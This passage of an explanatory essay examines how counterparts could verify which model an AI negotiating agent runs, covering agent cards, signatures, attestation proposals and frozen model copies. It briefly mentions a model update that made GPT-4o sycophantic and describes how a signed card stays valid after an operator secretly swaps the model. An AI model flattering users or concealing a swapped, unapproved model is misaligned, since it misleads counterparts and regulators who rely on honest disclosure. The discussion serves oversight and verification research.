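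specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists a name, a description, a version and a list of skills among the required fields. The version in Google Cloud's *AgentCard* is the agent's, so an agent could stay at version 2.0 while its model changed several times. Google Cloud gives a longer list of fields elsewhere, which includes the agent's provider and optional signatures but nothing for the model. Storyteq, a software company whose platform uses A2A, tells people building agents not to expect a field for model selection.

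An operator could still name the model in the description and sign the card cryptographically. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the signature covers the card's contents. It can show that the holder of a particular key signed them and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true. In AG2's example, the programmer chooses the model in one line and sets up the signing in the next. If the programmer changed the model, the card's signature would still be valid, but a different model would be negotiating.

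Researchers have proposed several ways to disclose more:

- *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) lets a counterpart request a signed statement of an agent's model details and version. The request includes a random number to show that the reply is fresh. The counterpart still has to trust whoever signs it.
- *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) would record a fingerprint of the model and its version. If a regulator had approved only version 2.1, a mismatch would expose an agent secretly running version 3.0-beta. But the mismatch appears only if the record reflects what is actually running.
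- *AgentDID* (2026) adds a live test, because identity credentials can stay the same while an agent's condition changes. The agent has to complete a small "probe task". This tests whether the agent is working, not which weights it uses.
- *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks the model, its tools and a fingerprint of its instructions just before the model runs, and refuses the request if any of them differs from the approved version.

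The last proposal would detect an edited prompt or a replaced model, either of which can change how an agent bargains. However, the researchers tested it only in a simulation, where the checks ran inside the same process as the agent and produced no signed report for outsiders. They note that a full system would also measure the program files and the host machine, and let a remote party check the results.

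SPIRE, which is in use today, does part of this within a single organisation. It checks a program before issuing it credentials, according to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field. It can check the fingerprint of the container image, the package of files the program runs from. If the package includes the weights, replacing them changes the fingerprint. An outside supplier would still depend on the operator's administrators to set up the checks honestly.

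None of these systems yet lets a supplier verify which model wrote an offer from a firm it doesn't trust. Even reliable disclosure could backfire, because being recognised helps a stubborn agent in the demand game, so its operator might be glad to reveal the model. Disclosure puts pressure on that operator only if counterparts can trade with someone else or the marketplace can exclude the agent.

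### Operators who don't know, can't or won't

Each of the operator's remedies requires someone who knows about the problem and is able and willing to fix it. Project Deal's participants mostly didn't notice when they had a weaker agent, and some businesses may not know that they have an agent at all. In reply to Amazon's notice, one seller asked whether the service that filed its reimbursement claims would count as an agent. Another argued that the new rules would mainly affect software providers, because sellers rely on those providers for automation.

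When a provider runs the model, it is the operator and can replace an old model for thousands of customers at once. But if the provider has gone out of business and left its software on customers' machines, those customers may not know how to change the model.

Getting operators to change a copy's behavior is the harder problem, because they have little reason to fix an agent whose stubbornness is profitable. They are most likely to correct habits that hurt their own side. Correcting other habits takes pressure from a marketplace, a regulator or counterparts who refuse to deal.

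Some exposed servers have no identifiable owner, so there is nobody to ask for an update. They are probably less of a problem for bargaining than they seem, because an agent needs an account, a means of payment or a firm to act for to make an enforceable deal, and any of these can usually be traced to someone. A stranger could negotiate using a model on an open server, but could also switch to another model.

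### The advantages of copies that don't change

A fixed copy of a model keeps its bad habits, but it can also be more dependable. A firm that needs about 1,500 negotiations to measure how its agent bargains can run them once on a fixed copy. If it used a hosted model that changed every month and repeated the test each time, it would need 18,000 a year. An operator with a fixed copy also avoids unexpected changes like the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

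*Who is the 'I' in AI?* similarly treats a model's rarely changing properties as a basis for trust in long-term relationships between agents. The audit remains valid only while the instructions, tools and surrounding code also stay the same, so fingerprinting the prompt is useful. The audit also can't cover every new counterpart the agent will meet.

Good dispositions persist too. A copy that reliably proposes an even split will keep doing so even if its developer later releases a more aggressive model. Such copies could restrain other agents. In the 100-unit demand game, if a sixth of an agent's encounters were with frozen copies that always demand 50, the agent could not gain by switching from 50 to 60, because too few of its counterparts would settle for 40.

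Fixed copies could also make surrogate goals more credible. Alice will threaten to burn money only if she trusts Bob's agent to take that threat as seriously as one involving the advertisements. If the surrogate goal depends on a program that Bob can easily switch off, she has little reason to trust it. Bob could fine-tune the goal into an open-weight model and publish the file for her to test, but he would still have to prove that his agent was running that file.
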